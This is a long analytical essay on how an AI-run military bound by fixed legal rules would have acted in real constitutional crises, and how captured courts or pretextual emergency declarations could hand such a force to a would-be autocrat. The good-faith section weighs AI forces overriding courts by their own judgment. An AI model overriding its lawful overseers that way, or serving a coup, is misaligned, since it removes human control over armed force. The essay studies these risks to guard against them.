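Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019, but his opponents controlled the legislature. In February 2020 he sent soldiers into the Legislative Assembly to press it to approve a security budget. As Hernández (2025) notes in *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador*, he justified this by citing a constitutional article on special sessions. During the pandemic the Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court magistrates who make final rulings on the constitution, ruled against several of his emergency measures. Bukele disobeyed a number of these rulings and said in a national broadcast that if he were a dictator he would have had the magistrates shot.

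His party and its allies won the legislative elections of February 2021, and the new Assembly first met on 1 May. That evening it removed all five magistrates by 64 votes to 19 with one abstention, according to PTI's *El Salvador's new assembly votes to oust high chamber judges* (2021). The vote exceeded the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires. But the constitution also allows removal only for causes already set out in a law, and Hernández points out that the legislature had never passed that law.

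The Assembly also chose the replacements irregularly. Candidates should have come from a list of 30 names compiled by the National Council on the Judiciary. Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* that the ruling party's leader in the Assembly instead read out five names that his own deputies had not seen. After a five-minute recess, the deputies approved them one by one, each with 64 votes. One of the five was an adviser to the presidency.

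The removed magistrates issued a resolution that night declaring their removal unconstitutional. At 9.35 p.m. a police officer ordered the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the removed magistrates out of their offices, and the officer who received the order answered that he couldn't enforce it. Shortly before eleven, police escorted the new magistrates into the building. Four days later, the UN human rights office's expert on judicial independence said in a statement that the process lacked minimum guarantees of due process (OHCHR, 2021).

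On 3 September the new magistrates of El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber used a minor case, *Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021), to change the rules on presidential terms. A citizen had asked the Chamber to strip a woman of her political rights for publicly supporting Bukele's re-election, which the constitution makes a ground for losing them. The magistrates dismissed the case because press reports were not sufficient proof and the president had not said that he would stand again. But they also ordered the electoral tribunal to let a sitting president run for a second term. All five signed the ruling, which rejected a 2014 precedent of the same Chamber. They remarked that the change in the Chamber's membership was relevant because their predecessors had misread the constitution.

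Bukele won his second term in February 2024. The magistrates had written that nobody could be president for more than ten years, but in July 2025 the Assembly amended the constitution to allow re-election without limit.

On the night of 1 May, the actions of a force told to obey the highest court would have depended on its list of judges. With the old list, it would have enforced the removed magistrates' resolution and kept their replacements out, defending the constitution better than the police did. If an official had updated the list as soon as the deputies voted, the force would have treated the resolution as a statement by five private citizens. Bukele took the same view when he mocked the removed magistrates for writing rulings after they had lost their posts. By September the replacements were the only Chamber, and the force would have accepted their order.

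Relying on the constitution's text instead would not have been safe. Article 88 calls alternation in the presidency indispensable and makes insurrection a duty if anyone violates it. The new magistrates held that regular elections satisfy the article. A force that followed the text might have concluded that it had to rise against a president it would have had to protect under the highest court's ruling.

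### Venezuela, 2017

Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal did more than approve what the president wanted. For a few days it claimed the powers of the legislature.

Venezuela's opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly in December 2015. Before the new deputies took office, the outgoing pro-government majority appointed thirteen new magistrates to the Supreme Tribunal. The tribunal then suspended three opposition deputies over alleged vote-buying, which left the opposition short of a two-thirds majority. When the Assembly swore them in anyway, the tribunal held the whole Assembly in contempt and declared its acts void. In February 2016 the tribunal upheld an economic emergency decree that the Assembly had rejected.

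On 29 March 2017, in a ruling on oil joint ventures, the tribunal's Constitutional Chamber announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or give them to a body of its choice, for as long as the contempt lasted. Two days later the attorney general, Luisa Ortega Díaz, until then an ally of the government, said on live television that the constitutional order had broken down. President Nicolás Maduro called a meeting of his security council that night, and on 1 April the tribunal deleted the passages that had caused the outcry. It left the contempt finding in place, so the government still would not apply any law the Assembly passed. In August a new constituent assembly made up of government supporters took over lawmaking.

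The high command stood by Maduro throughout, and the National Guard confronted protests in which more than a hundred people died. When American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, the same chamber decided who took over the presidency.

A force told to obey the highest court would have recognised the Chamber as the legislature on 29 March and stopped doing so on 1 April. The episode exposes a weakness in one obvious improvement to the specimen rule. Designers who distrust presidential proclamations could require the legislature to approve any emergency. But if a court can take over the legislature's powers, the same magistrates can give that approval and then decline to forbid the deployment. The force would treat these as two separate safeguards, even though the same people had made both decisions.

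The partial retreat came after a government official openly opposed the government and foreign governments protested. Maduro's human commanders gave him no reason to back down, and a rule-bound AI force would not have given him one either.

### Pakistan, 1958 to 2007

Pakistan's judges ruled on the legality of military takeovers after the generals had taken power. People usually group these rulings under the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that an emergency can make an otherwise unlawful act lawful, although the first rested on a different theory.

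On 7 October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskander Mirza, abolished the constitution, declared martial law and put General Ayub Khan in charge of it. On 27 October the Supreme Court held in *State v. Dosso*, following the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, that a successful revolution creates its own legality. Ayub forced Mirza out that night, so within hours the court's reasoning applied to a different ruler. In 1972, after another general, Yahya Khan, had lost power, the court overruled *Dosso* and called him a usurper.

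General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, on 5 July 1977. In September Chief Justice Yaqub Ali agreed to hear a challenge from Bhutto's wife, Nusrat, and within days Zia forced him out. On 10 November the Supreme Court, under a new chief justice, unanimously upheld the takeover as necessary and said that it expected early elections. Zia had promised elections within 90 days of the coup, but he held none until 1985 and stayed in power until he died in 1988.

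General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan on 12 October 1999. In January 2000 he required judges to swear a new oath under his provisional constitutional order, and the chief justice and five colleagues refused and left the Supreme Court. On 12 May the remaining judges and their new colleagues unanimously upheld the coup. They let Musharraf amend the constitution and gave him three years to hold elections. He met that deadline but remained president until 2008.

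A force told to obey the highest court would have had no ruling to obey on the night of any of these coups. If it had also required orders from a lawful office-holder, as the specimen rule does, it would have refused Zia in July 1977 and Musharraf in October 1999. Both relied on the army to take power, so that refusal might well have stopped them. A ruling that arrives months later is much less useful to a plotter who needs the machines on the first night. But if a few loyal human units could get him through that night, the later ruling would bring him the whole force, which would then have no reason to desert him.

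The events of 2007 in Pakistan are better evidence for fixed rules. On 3 November Musharraf, who was then both president and army chief, suspended the constitution and declared an emergency. That evening seven Supreme Court judges issued an order forbidding military commanders and officials to act on it. The army ignored the order and confined the judges to their homes. About sixty senior judges refused or were not offered another oath, and later that month a remade Supreme Court upheld the emergency. Unlike Pakistan's army, a rule-bound force that received the seven judges' order would have obeyed it, but it would have switched to Musharraf's side about three weeks later, after the remade court's ruling.

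### Madagascar, October 2025

Madagascar's highest court gave power directly to the colonel who had taken it. Large protests over water and electricity cuts began in September 2025, and the security forces' response left at least 22 people dead, according to the United Nations. On 11 October CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, joined the protesters. The charity Money for Madagascar (2025) reported that the unit had announced it would not "follow illegal orders" to shoot them. President Andry Rajoelina left the country the next day without resigning, reportedly on a French military aircraft.

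*Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar* (Ramasy, 2025) gives the clearest account of the following two days. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over the president's functions if the presidency falls vacant. General Richard Ravalomanana, an ally of Rajoelina, held that post. On 12 October senators removed him at the request of the Senate's standing committee, although the Senate's rules require a two-thirds vote. The same day, a vice-president of the National Assembly asked the High Constitutional Court to rule on the crisis. The constitution allows only the heads of institutions and local governments to make such requests.

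On 14 October Rajoelina issued a decree dissolving the National Assembly, but the deputies ignored it and impeached him with 130 votes and one blank ballot. His office called the result "null and void", DW reported. Colonel Michael Randrianirina, the commander of CAPSAT, then announced that the army had taken power and suspended several institutions, including the High Constitutional Court. Later that day, the suspended court declared the presidency vacant and invited Randrianirina to act as head of state. He took the oath at the court on 17 October.

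Ramasy criticises nearly every step of the decision. The judges did not address whether the Assembly's vice-president could bring the case. They relied on a power to regulate state institutions that comes from their own 2018 ruling and has no explicit basis in the constitution. They described Rajoelina's departure as a "passive abandonment" of office. With the Senate president gone, authority should have passed to the cabinet acting collectively, but the judges found the cabinet incapable of governing and chose the army. Ramasy concludes that the court legalised a coup, as its predecessors had done in 1972, 1975, 2002 and 2009.

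The judges' decision is partly defensible. The president had fled, crowds were celebrating, and someone had to govern. The judges may have thought it better for the colonel to govern with a court ruling and a deadline than without them. They may also have been afraid of him, since he had suspended their court that afternoon. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

The ruling has been useful to Randrianirina. Channels Television's *Army Colonel To Be Sworn In As Madagascar President* (2025) reported that he denied carrying out a coup and pointed to the court's support. The Malagasy presidency's *Décret n° 2025-1114 portant nomination des membres du Gouvernement* (2025), which appointed his ministers on 28 October, including the minister of the armed forces, cited the ruling by number in its preamble as the source of his authority.

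International bodies disagreed over the transfer of power in Madagascar. Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* explains that the Southern African Development Community, which had suspended the country after the 2009 coup, did not do so this time because a court had handed over power. The African Union immediately suspended Madagascar for an unconstitutional change of government. In effect, the regional bloc judged the transfer by its legal form and the African Union judged it by what had happened.

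A rule-bound force would have behaved like the regional bloc, recognising Rajoelina until the afternoon of 14 October and serving the colonel by that evening. If it had checked the ruling's signature, number and judges' names, it would have found them all in order.

A more attentive force might have noticed that the court asked Randrianirina to organise elections within 60 days, according to APAnews' *Madagascar court names military man interim president*. Software can track such a deadline, and a force that treated it as a limit on his authority would have stopped obeying him on 13 December. He now plans a presidential election in 2027.

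On 22 December Randrianirina decreed that three of the court's judges, all appointed by Rajoelina, had resigned. International IDEA's *Junta replaces three Constitutional Court judges following disputed resignations* (2025) reported that the judges denied resigning and said armed soldiers had escorted them from their homes to the ceremony where their successors were sworn in. Africanews' *Madagascar's top court dismisses lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the court rejected an opposition deputy's request to remove Randrianirina as inadmissible. So the court insisted on admissibility in May after passing over it in October, though the requirements for removing a head of state are different and the deputy's case may well have failed them. But a force that waited for this court to withdraw Randrianirina's authority would be relying on a court whose members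 he had partly chosen.

### The good-faith test

Davidson, one of the researchers behind the Forethought study, suggested a way round captured courts in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, was worried about AI systems that follow the law too faithfully. He said that the law is often unclear and that the United States exists because some British colonies broke it. Davidson agreed that automating an army builds in some answer to future constitutional crises, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

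He then proposed that an AI system could act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. He pointed out that without that condition, if the judges all wanted a coup, the system would predict their decision and carry it out. Filan thought good faith "tricky and hard to define". Davidson replied that the law already relies on ideas such as reasonable judgement, and that AI can work with fuzzy instructions as people do, without a mathematical definition. Filan said this had some merit. The exchange lasts about a minute and does not work the suggestion out in detail.

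The software might use the disputed order, the known facts, the constitution and past rulings to estimate the probability that honest judges would forbid the action, and refuse if that probability were above some threshold. This would probably have worked well in El Salvador, where several articles and a recent precedent stood against immediate re-election. It would probably have worked in Venezuela too, because few honest judges would claim a legislature's powers in a case about oil. In Madagascar the software might have concluded that honest judges would not choose the colonel. It would then have had to recognise either a cabinet whose prime minister had been in office for eight days and whose president had fled, or nobody.

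Having the force do nothing in such cases is riskier than it sounds. In the interview, Davidson argued that a plotter with 10 per cent of the military could succeed if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

Davidson's reply to Filan deals reasonably well with the difficulty of defining good faith, but other difficulties remain, including that a captured judge may be sincere. A president who wants a friendly court can look for lawyers who honestly believe that the popular will overrides old constitutional limits. El Salvador's new magistrates wrote at length that the constitution must adapt to the people's present wishes, and some of them may have meant it. Software that predicts what these judges would decide in good faith may therefore predict the ruling they gave. For it to predict what a better judge would decide, someone has to specify what that judge believes.

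Past rulings are also the software's main evidence of how honest judges reason, and a captured court adds new rulings to that record. After September 2021, the leading Salvadoran ruling on re-election allowed it. A system trained on the whole record would learn from that ruling unless its designers excluded the court's decisions after a certain date, and to choose the date they would have to decide when the court stopped being a real court.

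The AI force would therefore have to judge whether the courts were acting in good faith. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to produce and enforce law as well as be subject to it, and warns that legal doctrine could become malleable in their hands. An extreme example would be a force that overrides its country's highest court because it trusts its own view of good faith over the court's. Whether current AI models would judge reliably is disputed, and Kolt cites studies on both sides.

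A government could also turn the power against an honest court. When the Salvadoran deputies removed the magistrates, they accused them of issuing arbitrary rulings and making themselves a "superpower" above the other branches of the state, which was in substance an accusation of bad faith. A government could give its AI force the same accusation, in a long, well-argued brief, whenever a court forbade a deployment. A force under a simple rule to obey the court would ignore the brief, but one applying the good-faith test would have to consider it.

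Human soldiers who refuse to enforce a ruling they believe is corrupt are also passing judgment on the court. But each soldier decides individually and they may disagree, whereas thousands of machines that share a model would probably all reach the same conclusion at once.

### Can formal signs reveal capture?

Designers who don't want a machine to assess judges' motives could have it look for outward signs instead, such as irregular removals of judges, a missing quorum, unusual speed or a sudden reversal of precedent. These signs are easier to check than good faith. They appear to varying degrees when courts are captured or coerced, but also in court reforms and rulings that most lawyers accept as legitimate.

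In June 2003 Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, went on television to demand the impeachment of Supreme Court judges who were widely seen as loyal to an earlier president. By the end of 2004 the Senate had removed one of the nine judges and three had resigned under threat of impeachment. In 2005 the court struck down laws it had upheld in 1987 that gave amnesty for crimes of the military dictatorship. In outline, this resembles El Salvador, where a new president also attacked the judges, much of the court changed, and an important precedent fell.

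Something similar happened in the United States. In February 1870 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make creditors accept paper money for debts they were already owed. President Ulysses Grant nominated two new justices the same day, one of them to a seat that Congress had recently added. Fifteen months later the court reversed itself by five votes to four.

In 2009 Pakistan's Supreme Court, under its restored chief justice, declared the 2007 emergency unconstitutional, and about a hundred judges who had been appointed in its aftermath or had taken an oath under the emergency order lost their posts. An AI that measured threats to the courts by the number of judges removed would have rated this as much more serious than Musharraf's purge of judges in 2000.

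| Case | Change of judges beforehand | Irregular procedure | Time to ruling | Precedent reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 2021 | All five | Removal without a legal cause; no list of candidates | Four months after the removals | Yes |
| Pakistan, 2000 | Six left over the oath | New oath imposed by the army chief | Seven months after the coup | No |
| Madagascar, 2025 | None until afterwards | Admissibility passed over | Hours after the takeover | No |
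| United States, 1871 | Two added | None | Fifteen months after the first ruling | Yes |
| Argentina, 2005 | Four replaced | None, but under threat of impeachment | About two years after Kirchner's speech | Yes |

A quorum check would not have flagged the ruling in El Salvador, because all five magistrates signed it. Such a check could also have obstructed an honest court in South Korea. The Constitutional Court there needed seven judges to hear a case, and in October 2024, with three about to retire and no successors appointed, it suspended that requirement by its own order. Two months later the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The suspension let the court begin his case with six judges, and eight eventually removed him. A force with a strict quorum rule might have treated the early hearings as invalid, which would have helped Yoon.

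A ruling's speed is no better as a sign, because real emergencies require quick rulings. In 2025, an American judge ruled within days on the deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles.

Even fairly reliable warning signs of a captured court could lead the force to distrust more honest rulings than captured ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty disputed rulings comes from a captured court, and that the warning signs appear in 90 per cent of those rulings and 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 disputed rulings, the signs would appear in 45 captured ones and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the rulings that the force distrusted would be honest.

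Some signs of capture are more reliable than others. Kirchner issued a decree that opened his nominees to public comment before he sent them to the Senate, whereas the Salvadoran deputies voted on names they had heard minutes earlier. A machine could check whether nominees' names were public for, say, 30 days. It could also check whether the court's first important ruling benefited the person who had just changed its membership, although that requires some judgement about who benefits.

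A faction could also plan around these signs. After winning a two-thirds majority in the 2010 election, Hungary's governing party changed how the legislature nominates constitutional judges, and in 2011 it enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 15. It did this by amending the constitution through the prescribed votes, and removed no judge from that court by force. A machine looking for missing quorums and midnight swearings-in would have found very little to report. Davidson cites Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of a democracy whose leaders gradually removed its checks and balances.

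## Emergency declarations made on a pretext

The third clause of the specimen rule lets the force deploy inside the country only while an emergency is lawfully in force. A president can meet that condition without capturing a court if judges already let him decide whether an emergency exists. Courts have often accepted a president's word for the facts behind a declaration, and presidents have used that latitude to declare emergencies for reasons that were false, exaggerated or irrelevant.

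### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power depends on a triggering event, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and an official authorized to declare that it has happened. Some constitutions also set a date when the declaration lapses, let a court review it, or require another body to ratify it. The table covers three such powers, which presidents used in the Philippines in 1972, Tunisia in 2021 and the United States in 2025.

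| Part | Philippines, 1935 constitution | Tunisia, Article 80 | United States, section 12406 | What a document can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering fact | Invasion, insurrection or rebellion, or imminent danger of one | Imminent danger to the country that hampers the normal working of the state | Invasion or rebellion, danger of either, or inability to enforce federal law with the regular forces | That somebody asserted it |
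| Who declares | President | President, after consulting the prime minister and the speaker | President, with orders issued through state governors | Nearly everything, if the record of office-holders is honest |
| Who must ratify | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | That a vote took place |
| Time limit | None | None fixed | None | Everything |
| Who may review | Not stated | Constitutional Court, after 30 days | Not stated | Whether a ruling exists |

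A machine needs only a clock to enforce a time limit on an emergency declaration, and it can check who issued the declaration against a register of office-holders. If a legislature has to ratify the declaration, the machine could count the votes, but the count would not show whether soldiers had kept some members out. Checking whether the emergency is real is much harder, because the proclamation that asserts it comes from the person who wants the troops.

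The wording of a law can leave almost no fact to check before its powers apply. Section 12406 of Title 10 applies when "there is a rebellion", but one section of the Insurrection Act applies whenever the president *considers* that obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. His signature is good evidence that he considers this, or at least that he claims to. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A machine that checked only whether some emergency was lawfully in force in the United States would therefore have found one for more than four decades. Designers would have to list the emergencies that count, and a faction would then look for the one with the fewest conditions.

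A pretext can rest on a staged event, an exaggerated one, or a real one that the president uses for another purpose. Better evidence could in principle expose a staged attack. When a president exaggerates, every report of a thrown bottle may be accurate, and the dispute is over whether the incidents amount to a rebellion. If the crisis is real and he wants the powers for something else, confirming that the crisis exists won't reveal the pretext.

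### The attack on Enrile's car

On the evening of 22 September 1972, gunmen supposedly ambushed the car of Juan Ponce Enrile, the Philippine defence minister, in Greater Manila. Enrile was unhurt because he was travelling in his escort's car. President Ferdinand Marcos wrote in his diary that night that the attack made martial law necessary. Soldiers began arresting opposition politicians and journalists within hours, and Marcos announced martial law on television the next evening. The constitution required him to leave office at the end of 1973.

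Enrile turned against Marcos in February 1986 and told reporters from a rebel-held military camp that the ambush had been staged. Primitivo Mijares, a journalist who had worked for Marcos before defecting, had made the same claim in a book ten years earlier. But in his 2012 memoir Enrile insisted that the attack was real. Each version suited him when he gave it, since in 1986 he needed to distance himself from a falling dictator and in 2012 he was president of the Senate. Most historians believe the 1986 admission.

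Marcos's proclamation was dated 21 September, the day before the ambush, and cited a communist rebellion and fighting in the south of the country. Both were real, although he exaggerated the communists' strength. The ambush was more a dramatic occasion than a legal ground, so a machine that read the proclamation would have had no reason to check who shot at the car. It would have found a genuine signature from the lawful president, a correct reference to the constitution, and no court ruling against the measure. The Supreme Court had decided in 1971, in *Lansang v. Garcia*, that it could examine the facts behind an emergency measure, but it did not rule on the petitions of Marcos's detainees until September 1974, when it dismissed them. Martial law formally lasted until 1981.

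After Marcos fell, the Philippines rewrote its martial law power. Under the 1987 constitution, martial law lapses after 60 days unless Congress extends it, and the president must report to Congress within 48 hours. Congress can revoke the declaration, and any citizen can ask the Supreme Court to review its factual basis, which the court must do within 30 days. President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law in 2017, when Islamist militants seized much of the city of Marawi. The court upheld his declaration in *Lagman v. Medialdea*, holding that it would review whether he had sufficient grounds to believe there was a rebellion, but would not verify every fact he cited. The case was fairly easy because the battle in Marawi was real. Still, the judges left most of the fact-finding to the president, even under a clause written to prevent another declaration like Marcos's in 1972.

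### Drones over Pyongyang

A government can also provoke a real attack as a pretext, which is harder to detect than staging one. South Korean prosecutors accused former President Yoon Suk Yeol of attempting this. North Korea had complained that South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang three times in October 2024 and dropped propaganda leaflets. KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that Kim Yong-hyun, then the defence minister, issued a vague denial, after which his ministry would neither confirm nor deny the flights. On 3 December Yoon declared martial law, which the National Assembly voted down within hours.

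On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon and Kim of aiding an adversary and abusing their power, and sentenced each to 30 years in prison. The judges found that they had tried to provoke North Korea into an armed attack, or something close to one, to manufacture a national emergency. The court also sentenced the former head of military counterintelligence to 15 years, finding that he had discussed the timing and conditions for martial law with Kim and had helped hide the operation (Yeo 2026, *Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case*).

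Yoon denies all of this. His lawyers told the court that he neither ordered nor approved the flights, and that the military was responding to months of North Korean balloons filled with rubbish (Japan Today, *South Korea court sentences ex-President Yoon to 30-year jail term*, 2026). The balloons were real, so the innocent explanation is not absurd, but the court found that the operation could not have gone ahead without Yoon's approval. A higher court may see the evidence differently if he appeals. He is already appealing against a life sentence for insurrection imposed in February.

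If the flights were meant to provoke a clash, they failed, although tensions rose. Yoon declared martial law anyway, citing mostly political grievances such as the opposition's impeachment of officials and its cuts to his budget. If North Korea had shelled a border town instead, a rule-bound force would have found a valid proclamation, and its own sensors would have confirmed the explosions. To discover the pretext, it would have needed to know about operations that people in its own government were trying to conceal. The criminal court reached its verdict 20 months after the flights.

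### Tunisia's missing court

Tunisia was in a real crisis by July 2021. Covid-19 had overwhelmed its hospitals, the economy was in poor shape, and the president, the prime minister and parliament had been deadlocked for months. On 25 July, after protests in several cities, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. Crowds celebrated in the streets that night.

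Saied invoked Article 80 of Tunisia's 2014 constitution to suspend parliament. The article allowed the president to take exceptional measures in the face of imminent danger, but it also kept parliament in continuous session while the measures lasted. A machine that compared his announcement with the article could have found that conflict without knowing anything about hospitals or protests, but one that checked only whether he had cited the right article would have missed it. A careful reading of documents would have helped more in this case than in any of the others here.

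The article also required Saied to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament. Saied said he had, but the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, denied it. Soldiers kept Ghannouchi out of the parliament building that night.

After 30 days, the speaker or 30 deputies could ask the Constitutional Court whether the exceptional circumstances still existed, and the court had 15 days to answer. But Tunisia had no Constitutional Court. Parliament had elected only one of the four members it was supposed to choose, and in the spring of 2021 Saied had refused to sign a bill that would have made it easier to elect the rest. In August he extended his measures until further notice, and in September he gave himself the power to legislate by decree. He dissolved parliament in March 2022, after deputies met online and voted to end the measures. That September the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights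 ordered Tunisia to restore constitutional democracy and set up the Constitutional Court within two years.

Under the specimen rule, a force in Tunisia would have found no ban from a competent court because no such court existed. The rule therefore gives a president a reason to keep the court's seats empty. Designers could close this gap by treating every emergency as unlawful while the reviewing court is missing, but in Tunisia that would have made Article 80 unusable from 2014 onwards, even during an invasion. It would also let a minority in parliament disarm the government by refusing to fill the court's seats.

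### How far American courts defer

The National Guard deployments of 2025 led to the best-documented recent dispute over whether a president exaggerated an emergency. The Guard consists of part-time soldiers whom state governors command unless the president calls them into federal service. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), protesters in and around Los Angeles threw concrete and fireworks at federal officers on 6 and 7 June and used rubbish containers as a battering ram on a garage gate. On 7 June President Trump called up 2,000 members of California's Guard against the wishes of the governor, Gavin Newsom. Hegseth, the defence secretary, called up 2,000 more two days later.

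They relied on section 12406, which also requires the president to issue his orders through the governor. Hegseth sent the orders to the general who runs California's Guard, under a heading that included "Through: The Governor of California", and the general forwarded them to Newsom. The appeal judges thought this probably met the requirement. Software that checked for the right heading would also have accepted the orders.

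On 12 June a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ordered Trump to return control of the troops to Newsom because he found neither a rebellion nor any inability to enforce the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order almost immediately. On 19 June a three-judge panel let the deployment continue, relying largely on a nearly 200-year-old case.

Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to report for service in the War of 1812. A court martial fined him, and when his property was seized, he sued to get it back, arguing that President Madison's call-up was invalid. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Joseph Story wrote that the power to decide whether the danger was real belonged "exclusively to the President", not to each officer and militiaman. He reasoned that military emergencies need prompt obedience, and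 that when a law lets someone act on his own opinion of the facts, that person is the sole judge of them. If a president abused the power, Story wrote, the remedy lay in elections and in Congress. The court extended this reasoning to unrest inside the country in *Luther v. Borden* (1849), a case about two rival governments in Rhode Island.

The administration argued in 2025 that this history put Trump's decision beyond any review. The panel disagreed, citing *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Supreme Court rejected a Texas governor's use of troops to limit oil production in counties he had declared to be in insurrection. The panel decided that a court may check whether a president's finding is "a colorable assessment of the facts and law" (one that is at least plausible) within a range of honest judgement. A president could not act without evidence, for an obviously absurd reason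 or in bad faith. Otherwise courts owed him "a great level of deference", and on that standard the violence in Los Angeles was enough to show that he could not enforce the law. The panel did not decide whether there had been a rebellion.

The test was harder to apply in Portland, Oregon. Trump called up Oregon's National Guard in late September 2025, and Judge Karin Immergut blocked him because she saw little violence there at the time of the order. On 20 October another Ninth Circuit panel sided with Trump in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), faulting her for discounting most of the evidence from June to September. Above the Law, a legal news site, objected that the statute is written in the present tense. On 28 October the full court agreed to rehear the case and threw out the panel's decision (Wilson and VanderHart 2025, *Federal appeals court will rehear case over National Guard deployment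 to Portland*). By then the Justice Department had admitted and expressed regret for errors in what it had told the judges about how many federal officers the government had needed to move to Portland (Law & Crime, *'Vacated'*).

Several Ninth Circuit judges criticised the standard itself. In October, in a statement attached to an order, Judge Marsha Berzon objected to the June panel's deference and contrasted it with an American tradition of resisting the use of soldiers for law enforcement. In December, Judge Jay Bybee urged his colleagues in a separate filing to rethink the standard.

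On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court decided a parallel case from Chicago, *Trump v. Illinois*, on different grounds. The majority held that the "regular forces" in section 12406 are probably the regular military. On that reading, a president can use this clause to call up the Guard only if he is unable to enforce the law with the army, and the clause probably applies only where the army could legally enforce the law, which it rarely can. The majority expressly left open whether courts may review a president's findings of fact.

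Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. Trump had stated in his order that the regular forces were not sufficient, and Alito thought the statement "sufficient on its face" because courts presume that presidents act properly. This is close to how a machine that only checks documents would treat the order. Alito also thought the facts supported Trump. Rioters near Chicago had rammed vehicles and injured more than 30 federal officers, and he thought the trial judge had dismissed this evidence for poor reasons. Anyone who argues that the deployments were purely a pretext has to address this evidence.

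On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled by two votes to one that Trump had illegally federalised the National Guard in Los Angeles. The same three judges had unanimously sided with him in June 2025. This time they had to consider whether the city had been in rebellion, which the majority defined as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), the majority found that Trump's claim of a rebellion fell outside the range of honest judgement. The troops had left long before the ruling. The law professor Somin (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the ruling matters mainly because it treats such decisions as reviewable and gives the president only limited deference.

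The administration had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling. *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that the majority refused to allow this partly because parties could otherwise avoid an unfavourable precedent and keep the same arguments for later. Judge Mark Bennett dissented, arguing that the court should not have ruled once the government wanted to withdraw (Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*).

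The Ninth Circuit reviews a president's findings under a test the president can fail, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether anyone may review them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that *Trump v. Illinois* leaves room for a president to send troops in other ways, by claiming inherent constitutional power to use regular troops or by invoking the Insurrection Act, though the decision's reasoning creates obstacles to both.

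### When no court has struck a declaration down

Designers could replace the word "lawfully" in the third clause with a simpler test that accepts any declaration no court has struck down. The force would then treat a court's decision not to intervene as proof that the emergency is real. But a judge who defers relies on the president for the facts, and decides only that the president's claim is not bad enough to overturn. The force would therefore rely indirectly on the president's own account of the emergency.

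Story's reliance on voters and Congress is less reassuring when the president is using the troops against Congress or to avoid an election. Story also had in mind a militia of citizens. Mott lost his case, but he had stayed at home, and a president who called up the militia for an obviously bad reason would have faced many more refusals like his.

A test that looks only for a court's ban would also have worked unevenly in 2025. In Illinois, within a week of Trump's order, a judge barred him from deploying the Guard, though the courts let him keep command of it. A force following the specimen rule would have stood down there. In Los Angeles, Breyer also acted quickly, but the appeals court suspended his order before it took effect, so the force would have continued to deploy. The judges who let it continue ruled the other way 16 months after the call-up. Either timetable might be too slow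 to stop a plotter who needs only a weekend.

Less deference also has risks. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case but not with all of the reasoning, gave the example of a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia while regular troops were too far away to help. He thought that under the majority's reading the president presumably could not call up the Guard under section 12406 even then. A machine that applied that reading strictly would not deploy to protect the courthouse. Kavanaugh also warned that presidents might turn to the regular army instead.

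### Could the force check for itself?

An AI force would probably have cameras, drones and plenty of other data, so designers might tell it to verify the emergency before acting. Under *Martin v. Mott*, this would put the machines in Mott's position, judging for themselves whether the president was right. A legislature could authorise them to do so, but how well they did it would depend on which fact triggers the emergency power.

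An AI force's sensors should be good at checking whether physical events happened. A government could hardly persuade a force with its own satellites and border drones that an army had invaded when none had. A staged ambush on one car would also be less convincing if the force required signs of armed rebellion in several places at once. The force would be harder to deceive with a staged emergency than a soldier in Manila in 1972, who relied on the radio for news.

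Even honest operators can misread their instruments. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were firing torpedoes at them. The crews relied on radar and sonar at night in bad weather, and the attack almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene cabled within hours that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night anyway, and three days later Congress gave him broad authority to use force in the region.

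Sensors are much less useful when the president exaggerates. Cameras in Los Angeles would have confirmed the concrete, the fireworks and the shattered windows, but not whether the crowd was organised against the government as a whole, which the Ninth Circuit eventually had to decide. It is even harder to verify that the president is unable to enforce the law. Alito pointed out that a court would need to survey all the nation's military needs to decide whether the army was unable to do so, and that only the president and his subordinates are equipped for that. The AI force would have to get most of that information from them.

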